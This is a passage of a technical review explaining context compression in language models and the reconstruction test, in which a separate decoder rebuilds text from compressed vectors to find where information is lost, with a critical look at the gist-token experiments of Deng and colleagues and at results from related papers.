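# Reconstructing text from compressed representations to find where language models lose information

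## Compressed context and the reconstruction test

Context compression methods replace a long text inside a language model with a small set of vectors (lists of numbers), called the compressed representation. A language model normally takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores data about each one while the text is in use. After compression, it stores only the vectors and works from those. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Silver Bullet or a Compromise for Full Attention?*, found that compressed models came close to ordinary ones at answering questions about long documents but fell well behind when a task needed the exact wording. Researchers use the reconstruction test to look for the cause of such failures. They train a separate model to rebuild the original tokens from the vectors and treat its errors as a sign of where the content was lost.

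### What a long text costs

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which spend much of their computation on attention. In every layer, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and uses the results to decide how much of each earlier value to add to the current token's state. A text of n tokens needs on the order of n² comparisons, so doubling the length of the text quadruples this part of the computation.

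The model generates its answer one token at a time, and each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Most implementations store these in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step, as *KV-Distill* (2025) explains. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. Deng and colleagues note that for Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the cache for a 128K-token text can take up as much memory as the model itself. Models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept millions. Gou (2026), in *From Long Context to Selective Memory*, notes that longer texts increase the delay before the first output token, as well as the memory and bandwidth that the cache uses.

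Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, calculates how much computation compression could save in an ideal case. If n tokens are split into s chunks and each chunk is turned into one vector, attention within the chunks takes s × (n/s)², or n²/s, comparisons, and attention among the vectors takes s². The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal, at s = n^(2/3), and the work then grows as n^(4/3) instead of n². A million tokens would be split into ten thousand chunks of a hundred tokens, and each stage would take about 10⁸ comparisons instead of 10¹². Measured savings are more modest. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Structural Bottleneck*, timed the generation of 128 tokens from 2,048-token texts in batches of eight. Generation took 101 seconds with the full text and 29 seconds, including two seconds of compression, with a compressor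 that left one vector for every four tokens.

A simpler way to shorten a text is to delete the less informative words. Anyone can then see what is missing by reading the words that remain. Finding out what a set of vectors holds takes an experiment, because people can't read vectors directly.

### From a text to a few vectors

The path runs in one direction:

text → compressor → compressed representation → reader → answer

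In the notation of Ye and colleagues, the compressor takes a text of N tokens and produces K vectors of d numbers each, with K much smaller than N. The compression ratio is N/K, so compressing 512 tokens into 128 vectors gives a ratio of 4. The reader is the language model that receives those vectors in place of the text, together with a question. The compressor usually runs before anyone asks the question, so the question can't guide which details it keeps.

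Most compressors are slightly modified language models. The researcher appends K special tokens, called gist tokens, to the text and runs the model over the whole sequence. In each layer, the gist tokens attend to the text and take in some of its content. At the end, the system keeps only what has accumulated at the gist positions. Gist tokens are also called memory tokens, beacons or compression slots.

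In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) put gist tokens between an instruction and the rest of the input, and changed the attention mask so that later tokens could attend to the gist tokens but not to the instruction. *Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts* (Chevalier, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) introduced AutoCompressors, which process a document in segments and pass each segment's summary vectors (50 for up to 2,048 tokens) to all later segments as extra input. *In-context Autoencoder for Context Compression in a Large Language Model* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the in-context autoencoder (ICAE), in which a lightly retrained copy of a language model compresses the text into 128 memory slots and the unmodified original model reads them. *500xCompressor* (Li, Su and Collier, 2024) kept that arrangement but gave the original model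 the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer, where ICAE supplies only their final output vectors. Activation Beacon, from *Long Context Compression with Activation Beacon* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), inserts a gist token after every few ordinary tokens, and keeps the gist tokens' keys and values while discarding those of the ordinary tokens.

The methods differ in training objective as well as layout, which affects how to interpret a reconstruction score. ICAE and 500xCompressor learn with an autoencoding loss, which rewards rebuilding the input from the compressed representation. Mu and colleagues train gist tokens only on how well the model then follows instructions. AutoCompressors and Activation Beacon learn from how well the model predicts the text that follows. The last three methods are not trained to reproduce the input's exact words, so a poor reconstruction may simply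 reflect their training objective.

A design's performance also depends on how it is trained. Li and colleagues report that 500xCompressor regenerated scientific abstracts better than ICAE at every compression ratio they tried. Ye and colleagues trained both designs the same way on question answering and found that ICAE did better. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ICAE reached an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 56.2, compared with 17.5 for 500xCompressor. With a three-billion-parameter model, the scores were nearly level, at 65.9 for ICAE and 64.5 for 500xCompressor.

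### Three ways to lose a tracking number

Suppose a system compresses a delivery record that contains a twelve-digit tracking number. A user asks for the number, and the reader gives a wrong one. The fault can lie in three places.

- The compressor never wrote the digits into the vectors. It may have kept the fact that there is a tracking number and lost the number, in which case nothing further along the path can bring it back.
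- The digits are in the vectors, but in a form that is hard to decode. They may be spread over thousands of coordinates in a pattern that a model would need long training to undo.
- The digits are there and a decoder could extract them without much trouble, but the reader does not use them. It may never have learned to, or it may fall back on what such numbers usually look like.

The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ greatly. If the digits never reached the vectors, the remedy is a better compressor or more vectors. Retraining the reader could help if it ignores content that is in the vectors, but would not help if the content is missing.

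A model can regenerate part of a compressed text incorrectly and still answer a question about it correctly, and the reverse also happens. Li and colleagues give an example from a mathematics abstract that 500xCompressor had reduced from 96 tokens to 4. When the model regenerated the abstract, it wrote "Kato modules" instead of "Kato complexes", yet it correctly used "complexes" when answering a question on that point. In another answer, it left out a phrase that it had regenerated correctly. One abstract cannot show how common these mismatches are, but it does show that an answer can't be treated as a direct record of what the compressed vectors hold.

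### The test, step by step

The reconstruction test takes the reader out of the path and puts a different model in its place.

1. Take a trained compressor and freeze it, so that none of its weights change from this point on.
2. Run it over a large collection of texts and keep the vectors for each.
3. Train a new model, the probing decoder, to output the original tokens from those vectors.
4. Run both on texts that the decoder did not meet in training, and compare the output with the original token by token.

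Ye and colleagues froze compressors that they had trained with Llama-3.2-3B at a compression ratio of 4. They fed the compressed vectors to a small, randomly initialized transformer with eight layers and 158 million parameters. They trained this transformer for 10,000 steps on 512-token texts from six question-answering datasets and scored it on the validation portions of the same datasets.

They had earlier given the vectors to the reader model, asked it to reproduce the passage, and measured how well it did. But each compressor had learned to produce input for that same model, so a good score could mean that the vectors held more of the text, or only that they suited that model. A decoder trained from scratch avoids this problem because the compressors never learned to produce input for it.

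The compressor is frozen while the decoder trains because it would otherwise adapt to the decoder, and the score would describe a different compressor. *Structured Recurrent Mixers for Massively Parallelized Sequence Generation* (2026) distinguishes information retention from information capacity. Information retention is how much of the input the states of an already trained model keep, and it is measured by training a decoder on the frozen model. Information capacity is how much the same architecture could store, which can be far more than the trained model retains. It is measured by training the encoder and decoder together for reconstruction.

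Testing on held-out texts guards against memorization. A decoder could memorize its training texts and reproduce them from very little information in the vectors. If the decoder is a pretrained language model, it may also have memorized texts from its pretraining data. Li and colleagues therefore tested on abstracts published after January 2024, since they report a knowledge cutoff of March 2023 for the Llama-3 model they used. This rules out recitation, but the decoder can still guess how a sentence is likely to continue. This source of error, the language prior, is covered in a later section.

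If the decoder reconstructs the tracking number and could not have guessed it, the number was in the vectors and the error came from the reader. If the decoder fails, the test alone cannot show whether the number is missing or just hard to decode.

### Scoring a reconstruction

Token accuracy is the share of positions at which the decoder's most likely token is the original one. A near miss counts as an error. Some papers use looser measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure the overlap of word sequences between two texts. The exact-match score of Ge and colleagues is stricter. It is the share of the text before the first error, so a 512-token text with its first mistake at token 257 scores 0.5.

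An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what input the decoder received. Under teacher forcing, the decoder sees the correct earlier tokens when it predicts each new one, even if it predicted some of them wrongly. In free generation, it sees its own earlier output instead, so a mistake changes the input to every later step. Small error rates add up even when mistakes don't affect later predictions. A decoder that gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently of the others, reproduces a 512-token text without error about 0.6 per cent of the time.

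*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for an extreme form of compression, in which an optimiser searches for a single input vector that makes Llama-3.1-8B output a particular text of 1,568 tokens. Average accuracy was 99.96 per cent under teacher forcing and 40.44 per cent in free generation. Free-generation accuracy had a standard deviation of 48.63 points across texts, close to the maximum possible for that average, so most texts must have come back either nearly whole or hardly at all. In further runs on three Llama models, teacher-forced accuracy was about 99 per cent, but free generation recovered less than 1 per cent. Nearly all of the teacher-forced errors in those runs were in the first two tokens, where errors do the most damage to free generation.

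Accuracy also discards the decoder's degree of confidence. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, keeps it:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},Z)$$

Here Z is the compressed representation and p is the probability the decoder assigns to the true token. The NLL is the decoder's average surprisal per token of the original text, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The formula assumes teacher forcing because it conditions each prediction on the true earlier tokens.

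An NLL is hard to judge without a scale, and Badger supplies one by comparing it with the NLL of a uniform guess over the vocabulary V. The result is the entropy ratio:

$$H_r = 1 - \frac{\text{NLL}}{\log |V|}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and a uniform guess scores 0. The Llama-3 vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a uniform guess has an NLL of log 128,256 = 11.76 nats per token. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the probing decoder reached an NLL of 4.294 on the vectors from ICAE, which gives a score of 1 − 4.294/11.76 = 0.635. That NLL is equivalent to choosing among 73 equally likely tokens at every position. The same NLL gives a lower score when the vocabulary is smaller. With the vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens that Badger mostly used, a uniform guess has an NLL of 9.03 nats, so the score would be 0.524.

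The uniform baseline is too weak for 0.635 to be read as the fraction of the text that survived, which is roughly how Badger describes the ratio. A uniform guess treats "the" and the rarest token in the vocabulary as equally likely, so any model that has learned some English beats it without using the vectors. The ratio can also be high when every predicted token is wrong. If a decoder always gives the true token a probability of 0.3 and some wrong token 0.4, its token accuracy is zero, its NLL is 1.20 nats, and its entropy ratio on the Llama-3 vocabulary is 0.90.

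Two entropy ratios are comparable only if the decoders worked under the same conditions. Ye and colleagues gave their decoder the correct earlier tokens as well as the vectors, while Badger's decoder had the harder task of producing all positions from the embedding alone. The compressor's training matters just as much. Ge and colleagues report a reconstruction loss below 0.05 for ICAE with up to about 500 tokens in 128 slots, compared with the 4.294 above for the same design at the same compression ratio. They trained their version on an autoencoding loss and decoded it with the seven-billion-parameter model it was built for. Ye and colleagues trained theirs on next-token prediction and question answering and decoded it with a small model it was not built for. The two numbers do not conflict, because each depends on the training and the decoder as well as on the ICAE design.

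Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, use a stronger baseline, namely the same language model without the vectors. Information gain is the fall in a text's total NLL, in bits, when the model also receives the compressed representation:

$$C_H = H_{\text{LM}} - H_{\text{LM}+Z}$$

Suppose a model predicts a 100-token passage unaided with a cross-entropy of 3 nats per token, or 433 bits in total. If adding the vectors reduces this to 1 nat per token, or 144 bits, the information gain is 289 bits. On the Llama-3 vocabulary, the entropy ratio is 0.915 with the vectors and 0.745 without them, so the 0.915 alone overstates how much the vectors contribute. Information gain measures only the difference they make. It depends on the vocabulary, however, and Kuratov and colleagues advise against comparing its absolute values across models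 with different vocabularies.

### What the vectors can hold in principle

Behind these scores stands a quantity that no decoder enters into. The mutual information between a text X and its compressed representation Z is the average amount by which knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about X:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

H(X) is the entropy of the text, a measure of how uncertain it is beforehand, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. By the data processing inequality, if a later step computes W from Z and nothing else that depends on X, then I(X;W) cannot exceed I(X;Z). Computation on the vectors therefore cannot add information about the original text, so the reader cannot restore digits that the compressor left out.

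The inequality also applies inside the compressor if we consider the complete state of a layer, meaning the vectors at all positions. This state determines everything that the later layers compute, so no later layer can hold more information about the input. If a decoder does better on the complete state of a later layer, the content has become easier to decode. The gist tokens are only part of the state, and in the next layer they can attend to the text again and take in more of it, so their information about the text may well rise from layer to layer.

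Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, combine the data processing inequality with a standard result called Fano's inequality to bound the rate of wrong answers. If the compressed memory can carry at most B bits and the answer Y to a question Q comes from a set 𝒴 of possible answers, the probability of error is at least

$$\frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

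whenever B is less than the information that the question requires. For a random identifier of 128 bits and a memory of 64 bits, the bound is 63/128, so at least 49 per cent of answers will be wrong whatever the architecture. Real compressed representations rarely come near this limit on raw size, since a few thousand 16-bit numbers have room for tens of thousands of bits. The bound shows that exact recall is expensive and the general topic of a text is cheap. It does not explain why a roomy vector should fail to hold a twelve-digit number.

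Mutual information is a very lenient standard. Badger distinguishes three senses of "invertible". In the strict mathematical sense, which requires a one-to-one correspondence between all possible inputs and outputs, language models are not invertible. In the second sense, which considers only a finite set of texts, almost every model is invertible, because each text gets a slightly different vector and a large enough lookup table could map them all back. Neither sense reveals much about memory, so he adopts a practical one, in which a model counts as invertible on a set of texts if someone can find the inverse mapping with a feasible amount of computing. He sets that limit at about 24 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

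A probing decoder's total NLL, averaged over texts, can never be lower than H(X | Z). Subtracting it from H(X) therefore gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, which a better decoder might raise. The information that a given class of decoders can extract from a representation is called its usable information, which the section on exact recovery covers.

"Bottleneck" has two meanings in this literature. Deng and colleagues use "compression bottleneck" to mean a place where content is lost and the model performs worse as a result, and "bottleneck" has that sense from here on. The information bottleneck of the computer scientist Naftali Tishby is a training principle under which content is lost on purpose. In Colaco and Lahjouji's version, training maximises I(Z;Y | Q), the information that the representation Z carries about the answer Y given the question Q, while keeping I(Z;H),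 its information about the history H of everything the model has read, under a budget. A compressor that followed this principle perfectly would drop every word that isn't needed to answer some future question, so it would do badly on a reconstruction test.

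## The gist-token experiment that placed the loss in the compressed tokens

Deng and colleagues ran a reconstruction test to explain why their compressed models did much worse at reproducing exact wording than at answering questions about long documents. They concluded that the gist tokens did not hold the missing text.

### Three layouts and one large gap

Deng and colleagues sort gist-token designs by what they keep and by where the gist tokens go. Recurrent-memory designs pass only the final output vectors to the next segment, and the others keep the keys and values from every layer. Coarse-grained designs put all the gist tokens at the end of a segment, and fine-grained designs spread them evenly through it.

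Suppose a text of twelve tokens is split into segments of four, with one gist token for every two ordinary tokens. In a coarse-grained design, the model reads x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄ g₁ g₂, drops the four x tokens, and keeps only g₁ and g₂ for the next segment. In a fine-grained design, it reads x₁ x₂ g₁ x₃ x₄ g₂, so g₁ can attend to two ordinary tokens and g₂ to all four. Fine-grained recurrent memory would need too many passes through the model, so Deng and colleagues compared the other three combinations. AutoCompressors use coarse-grained recurrent memory, the original gist tokens of Mu and colleagues are coarse-grained with keys and values, and Activation Beacon is fine-grained with keys and values.

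The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B and trained each design on three billion tokens, using 16K-token texts cut into segments of about 2,000 tokens. They picked the compression ratio for each text at random from 4, 8, 16 and 32, so they needed only one model of each design for all four ratios.

At a compression ratio of 4, the fine-grained design scored 60.6 on questions about retrieved documents, compared with 61.8 for full attention. On long-document questions, the scores were 40.3 and 41.6. The gap was much larger on synthetic recall, where the model must return the exact value for a key or an identifier hidden in a long text. Full attention scored 93.9, while the fine-grained design scored 40.6 at ratio 4, 26.9 at ratio 8 and 13.8 at ratio 16. A full-attention model trained on the same data still scored 91.0, so the extra training does not explain the gap.

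The coarse-grained designs did far worse. The one that keeps keys and values scored 14.2, even though it stores exactly as many of them as the fine-grained design that scored 40.6, so storage space can't explain the difference. Recurrent memory scored 11.2 at ratios 4, 8 and 16, so having four times as many gist tokens didn't improve its score.

### One gist token at a time

Deng and colleagues tested whether each gist token in the fine-grained design held the stretch of text just before it. A probing decoder had to rebuild that stretch from the one gist token, four tokens at ratio 4 and 32 at ratio 32. They tried a weak decoder with a single transformer layer and a strong one with eight billion parameters and its pretrained weights intact, which they identified as Llama3-8B in the first version of the paper. They report accuracy after 2,000 training steps, measured on PG19, a collection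 of books published before 1919.

| Compression ratio | Strong decoder: accuracy | Strong decoder: tokens right per gist token | Weak decoder: accuracy | Weak decoder: tokens right per gist token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77.3% | 3.1 | 53.9% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 39.9% | 3.2 | 19.2% | 1.5 |
| 16 | 19.3% | 3.1 | 9.6% | 1.5 |
| 32 | 10.0% | 3.2 | 5.1% | 1.6 |

Deng and colleagues published the accuracies. Multiplying each accuracy by the compression ratio gives the number of correct tokens per gist token. The researchers argued that copying a few recent tokens should be easy for a decoder this large if the gist tokens contained the content. They think that at high ratios the gist tokens keep a rough impression of the text but lose the detail.

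The strong decoder gets about three tokens right per gist token at every ratio. The weak decoder gets only about one and a half from the same gist tokens at ratio 8 and above, so the figure depends on the decoder as well as on the vectors, and the strong decoder's constant rate does not show that each gist token has a fixed capacity of three tokens. The vectors also have ample space for more than three tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the keys and values of one token contain 65,536 numbers across 32 layers, while picking out three tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 51 bits.

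A decoder that goes off course would produce the same pattern. Suppose it works in free generation, gets each token right with probability p as long as it has made no mistake, and gets nothing right after the first mistake. From a stretch of r tokens it will then recover, on average,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} p^k = \frac{p\,(1-p^r)}{1-p}$$

For long stretches, this levels off at p/(1 − p), whatever the ratio. With p = 0.61, the formula predicts accuracies of 19.2, 9.8 and 4.9 per cent at ratios 8, 16 and 32, and the weak decoder scored 19.2, 9.6 and 5.1. With p = 0.76, it predicts 35, 20 and 10 per cent for the strong decoder, which scored 39.9, 19.3 and 10.0. Both decoders scored well above the formula's predictions at ratio 4, so a gist token seems to keep a very short stretch better. From ratio 8 upwards, though, a limit on storage isn't needed to explain the falling percentages. A longer stretch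 may simply add more tokens after the first mistake, and a single extra word would be enough to make those tokens count as wrong, because it moves them all out of position.

Errors could cascade like this only if the model generated freely, building on its own earlier output, and the ACL version of the paper describes the score only as "token-level reconstruction accuracy". The model probably did generate freely. Under teacher forcing, where it sees the true earlier words, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters will normally guess far more than one token in ten of ordinary English prose without any gist token, so a score of 10.0 per cent at ratio 32 is hard to reconcile with that method. Accuracy at each position within the stretch would separate the two explanations, since cascading errors would leave the correct tokens bunched at the start, but Deng and colleagues give only the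 averages.

Two thousand steps is also a short training run for a probe; Ye and colleagues trained theirs for 10,000. Deng and colleagues report only one training loss per decoder (2.01 nats for the strong one and 2.64 for the weak one) and no curve, so a reader can't tell whether accuracy was still rising. The single loss suggests that each decoder had to learn all four ratios within those 2,000 steps.

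They don't report a run of the decoder on uncompressed states either, with the keys and values of the ordinary tokens in place of the gist token and the same amount of training. If the decoder had scored 99 per cent in that run, compression would account for nearly all of the shortfall at ratio 4. If it had scored 80, the 77.3 would mean that compression lost almost nothing. Without this control, it is still an assumption that copying recent tokens should be easy for this decoder.

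The probe also assumes that each gist token stores the information from the stretch before it, although the training doesn't require this. In the toy example, g₂ can attend to x₁ and x₂ as well as to x₃ and x₄, so the model may store part of the first stretch in g₂. The compressed model can use all the gist tokens together when it answers, unlike a decoder that receives them one at a time.

### Boundaries, surprises and long strings

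Deng and colleagues then described three ways the compressed models fail. They attributed these failures to the bottleneck, but the experiments measure the whole system, including how well the model reads its gist tokens.

The researchers called the first pattern "lost by the boundary". At the start of a segment, the model has just discarded the ordinary tokens of the previous one and must rely on gist tokens alone. Its perplexity (the exponential of the NLL) was high there and fell as the segment went on, while that of the full-attention model stayed fairly even. To measure the effect on tasks, they cut the context to its last k tokens and chose k to control where in a segment the answer would begin. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 49.8 with 1,024 tokens of context, 31.9 with 2,048 and 49.1 with 3,072. With 2,048 tokens, the answer starts exactly on a boundary.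 On BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks, the scores at the same three lengths were 57.0, 41.3 and 61.6.

The drop shows how heavily the model relies on uncompressed text. It would occur if the gist tokens lacked the content or if the model had never learned to extract it from them.

"Lost if surprise" concerns facts unrelated to the surrounding text. Deng and colleagues took passages about a named person and inserted one sentence giving a "special food" or an eight-digit "special number" for either that person or an unrelated "Mr. Tree". At ratio 4 the subject made no difference, with 84.5 per cent of the numbers recalled for the person and 84.4 for Mr. Tree. At ratio 8, recall of numbers was 69.2 per cent for the person and 59.0 for Mr. Tree, and recall of foods was 50.7 and 35.8. By ratio 32, recall was below 20 per cent in every condition and the gap had nearly closed.

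Deng and colleagues concluded that a model with limited memory prioritizes details that fit the theme. That may be right, but the model also has to find a fact before it can repeat it. A question about the person everyone else in the passage is writing about may be easier to match to the right gist tokens than a question about Mr. Tree.

The recalled numbers are also a check on the probe. An eight-digit number takes three tokens in the Llama-3 vocabulary, and the model cannot guess it. At ratio 8, the compressed model returned the whole number 69.2 per cent of the time when the number fitted the theme, whereas the strong probing decoder got only 39.9 per cent of single tokens right. The compressed model also scored higher at the other ratios, with 84.5 against 77.3 per cent at ratio 4, 26.3 against 19.3 at ratio 16 and 17.2 against 10.0 at ratio 32. The texts differ, and a sentence about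 someone's special number may stand out enough to get more than its share of the memory. Even so, the digits survived compression more often than the probe's figures suggest, so either the probe missed content in each gist token or the content was spread over several of them.

The last pattern, "lost along the way", appears with long strings. The task was to repeat a 32-digit identifier from the context. The compressed model got the first eight digits right in 77.3 per cent of cases, the first sixteen in 52.5 per cent, and all 32 in 38.2 per cent. With full attention, Llama-3.1-8B scored 100 per cent at all three lengths, and the much smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B scored 82.6 per cent at all three. When Qwen found the string, it copied all of it, so it must have failed only when it did not find the string. The compressed model often found the string but made errors partway through copying it.

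The success rate per digit rose as the copying went on. Of the answers with eight correct digits, 68 per cent went on to get sixteen right, and 73 per cent of those got all 32, even though the last step covers twice as many digits. A roughly steady risk of error at each step accounts for most of the decline in accuracy. Deng and colleagues explained the decline by saying that a long string is scattered across several gist tokens, which the model has to read in turn. The copy would fail if a digit was missing from one gist token or if the model failed to read a digit that was there.

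### Training the gist tokens to hold more

If the gist tokens lack the text, training them to hold more of it should improve recall. Deng and colleagues tried this by adding an autoencoding loss. During training, a single-layer decoder rebuilds the stretch of text before each gist token, and its loss is added to the usual next-token loss with a weight of 0.1. Following earlier research on autoencoders, they chose a weak decoder because it can do little to make up for poor vectors, which leaves more of the work to the compressor.

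They also tried a remedy with no reconstruction in it. Most tokens in ordinary text are predictable from the words just before them, so the next-token loss gives the model little reason to use its gist tokens. The second remedy puts more weight on tokens whose prediction depends on earlier segments. To find them, the researchers compare the probability that the original model gives a token with the full text and with the current segment alone. (The formula in the paper has this fraction upside down, presumably by a slip, because as printed it would favour the tokens that depend least on earlier text.)

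| Training | Recall at ratio 4 | Ratio 8 | Ratio 16 | Ratio 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss only | 40.6 | 26.9 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| With autoencoding | 62.0 | 34.8 | 14.7 | 13.1 |
| With reweighted tokens | 54.3 | 30.2 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| With both | 62.1 | 35.2 | 14.9 | 13.1 |

The gain of 21.4 points at ratio 4 is the paper's best evidence that the gist tokens had been missing information, because it came from an intervention, whereas the probe was only a measurement. The gain also appeared where the theory predicted it would. Scores on questions about documents hardly moved, rising by 0.3 and 0.5 points. Both remedies also eased the boundary problem. With 2,048 tokens of context, autoencoding raised the BBH score from 41.3 to 47.8, and reweighting raised it to 46.3.

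The reweighting result complicates this. It delivered nearly two-thirds of the gain without training the model to reconstruct anything, and adding it to autoencoding raised recall at ratio 4 by only 0.1 points. Both remedies seem to repair much the same weakness, which is that ordinary training requires little of the gist tokens. In this system one model both writes and reads the gist tokens, so either remedy could have improved the writing, the reading or both. Running the probe again on the retrained models would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Deng and colleagues don't report doing so. Without those results, it is also unclear whether the autoencoding loss failed at ratio 16 because it didn't get more text into the gist tokens or because the model couldn't use the additional text.

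Other results in the appendices suggest that the loss comes from training rather than limited storage. Fine-tuning on long-document tasks, with no reconstruction loss, raised recall from 54.1 to 66.3 at ratio 4, although some of the training data was synthetic and may have resembled the test. The paper does not explain why the starting score was 54.1 here and 40.6 elsewhere. Recall also depended heavily on the base model. With the same fine-grained design and ratio, Qwen2-7B scored 15.5, against 81.8 with full attention. Llama-3.2-3B scored 48.8, higher than the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, even though it has fewer layers in which to store keys and values.

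### Whether compressors should learn to reconstruct

In *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that compressors do better without an autoencoding loss. Their method, Semantic-Anchor Compression (SAC), divides the text into chunks and uses the middle token of each as an anchor, marked with a learned vector, instead of adding gist tokens. All tokens can attend in both directions, so an anchor can gather content from the whole text. The anchors' keys and values are the compressed representation.

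They pretrained SAC and 500xCompressor with different objectives, using Llama-3.2-1B, and then fine-tuned every version on the same question-answering data. These are the average F1 scores on six datasets of the kinds seen in fine-tuning:

| Compressor and pretraining | Ratio 5 | Ratio 15 | Ratio 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, next-token loss only | 63.6 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| SAC, both losses | 62.0 | 51.7 | 44.7 |
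| SAC, autoencoding only | 56.6 | 49.9 | 44.0 |
| 500xCompressor, next-token loss only | 53.2 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| 500xCompressor, both losses | 55.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 |

Autoencoding lowers SAC's score by 1.6 to 3.2 points. It raises 500xCompressor's score by two points at ratio 5 and slightly lowers it at the higher ratios. On six unfamiliar datasets, it changed that model's average by less than half a point at any ratio. The case against autoencoding is therefore reasonably good for SAC but weak as a general rule, which roughly matches Liu and colleagues' description of the loss as "not entirely essential".

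After pretraining, the version of SAC that learned only to reconstruct rebuilt its texts almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 99.94 out of 100. Yet at ratio 5 it ended up seven points behind on question answering compared with the version that had never practised reconstruction. *ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) reports a similar problem with a different compressor. Pure autoencoding gave near-perfect reconstruction at ratio 16 on texts of up to about 128 tokens, but the language model then tended to repeat the whole text instead of picking out what the task needed. ARC-Encoder still uses reconstruction in pretraining, but alternates it with the task of continuing a partly compressed text.

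Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop in performance. The first is that a compressor with limited room uses some of it to store words that no question will need. This is plausible, and it fits the larger drop at ratio 15 than at ratio 5, though not the smaller one at ratio 51. The second, that the autoencoding updates interfere with the rest of training, is less convincing. They infer this from finding that the gradients of the two training losses soon become almost orthogonal, but a small step at right angles to a loss's gradient leaves that loss unchanged to a first approximation. If the two objectives conflicted, their gradients would point in opposite directions.

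This does not much contradict Deng and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested question answering and summarisation. Deng and colleagues also found that autoencoding made almost no difference on questions about documents. Most of their gain came from exact recall, which Liu and colleagues did not test. The teams also used different amounts of autoencoding, since Deng and colleagues gave the loss a weight of only 0.1. Running SAC on 32-digit identifiers, with and without autoencoding, would do more to settle the disagreement than further tests of question answering.

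Compressor designers have since differed on whether to train with reconstruction. Li, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale*, trained compressors on nearly 400 billion tokens each, with a reconstruction task in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They included it partly to speed up training and partly to preserve the detail that exact retrieval needs. Serra Ortega, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding*, left reconstruction out, citing the SAC results. They trained their compressor first on next-token prediction, then on making the language model's answers match those it gives with the full text.

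The comparison by Serra Ortega and colleagues is a reason for caution about small differences on these benchmarks. They found SAC well behind Activation Beacon on question answering at ratio 16, with F1 scores of 60.1 and 69.8, whereas Liu and colleagues had found SAC well ahead at ratio 15, with scores of 55.0 and 40.3. Neither method uses an autoencoding loss, so the reversal must come from the base model, the training or the implementation. Adding an autoencoding loss lowers SAC's score by two or three points, which is small compared with these differences, although Liu and colleagues held the other conditions fixed when they measured it.

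### A bottleneck in the training scheme

Less than a year after the probe, some of the same researchers gave a different account of why gist tokens lose detail. In *UniGist*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined where a trained gist-token model directs its attention. Most tokens gave little attention weight to anything outside their own segment. Even in a retrieval task where the answer lay in an earlier segment, the gist tokens covering the relevant passage received little weight. The researchers attributed this to training in segments. For a token late in a segment, the model can keep the loss low by relying on hundreds of uncompressed neighbours, so predicting that token puts little pressure on the model to compress well.

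To fix this, they train without segments. They insert a gist token after every few tokens throughout the text, and each token can attend to all earlier gist tokens but only to about 128 ordinary tokens just before it. Anything further back is available only in compressed form, except for a few fixed tokens at the start. The model is trained only to predict the next token, with no reconstruction objective.

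Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and run at a compression ratio of 4, this model scored 91.3 on synthetic recall, compared with 61.8 for Activation Beacon and 99.3 for full attention, and the boundary effect disappeared. These scores are not comparable with those of the earlier study, because the new model had an instruction-tuned base and 16 billion tokens of further pretraining, compared with 3 billion for the old one. A test within the study better supports the explanation that nearby text lets the model avoid using its gist tokens. When the researchers varied the number of ordinary tokens in view, recall peaked at 128 and then declined.

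The attention results look like a fault in reading, the third way to lose a tracking number, whereas the probe had pointed to a fault in writing. The two are hard to separate in a jointly trained model. Under a next-token loss, a gist token is trained to store information only through the later tokens that attend to it. If they rarely attend to it, it gets almost no training signal and stores little of use, which makes attending to it even less useful. An autoencoding loss breaks this cycle by training the gist token directly, and a narrow window breaks it by forcing later tokens to attend to the gist token. Either change would raise recall, regardless of which fault came first.

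## What the last token's state keeps of a passage

Unlike a gist token, the last token of an ordinary passage isn't trained to stand in for other tokens. But it can attend to everything before it, so its vector could in principle summarise the whole text. Badger treats that vector, taken from the model's final layer, as the model's memory of the passage, and measures how much of the text a decoder can rebuild from it. For models trained to predict the next token, he finds that the decoder can rebuild "not very much".

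### Unrolling one vector into 512 inputs

Badger trained small models on FineWeb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. Some were transformers and the rest were masked mixers, which replace attention with a weighted sum over earlier positions, using weights that do not depend on the text. The passages were 512 tokens long, and the memory was a vector of 1,024 numbers in the mixers and 512 in the transformers.

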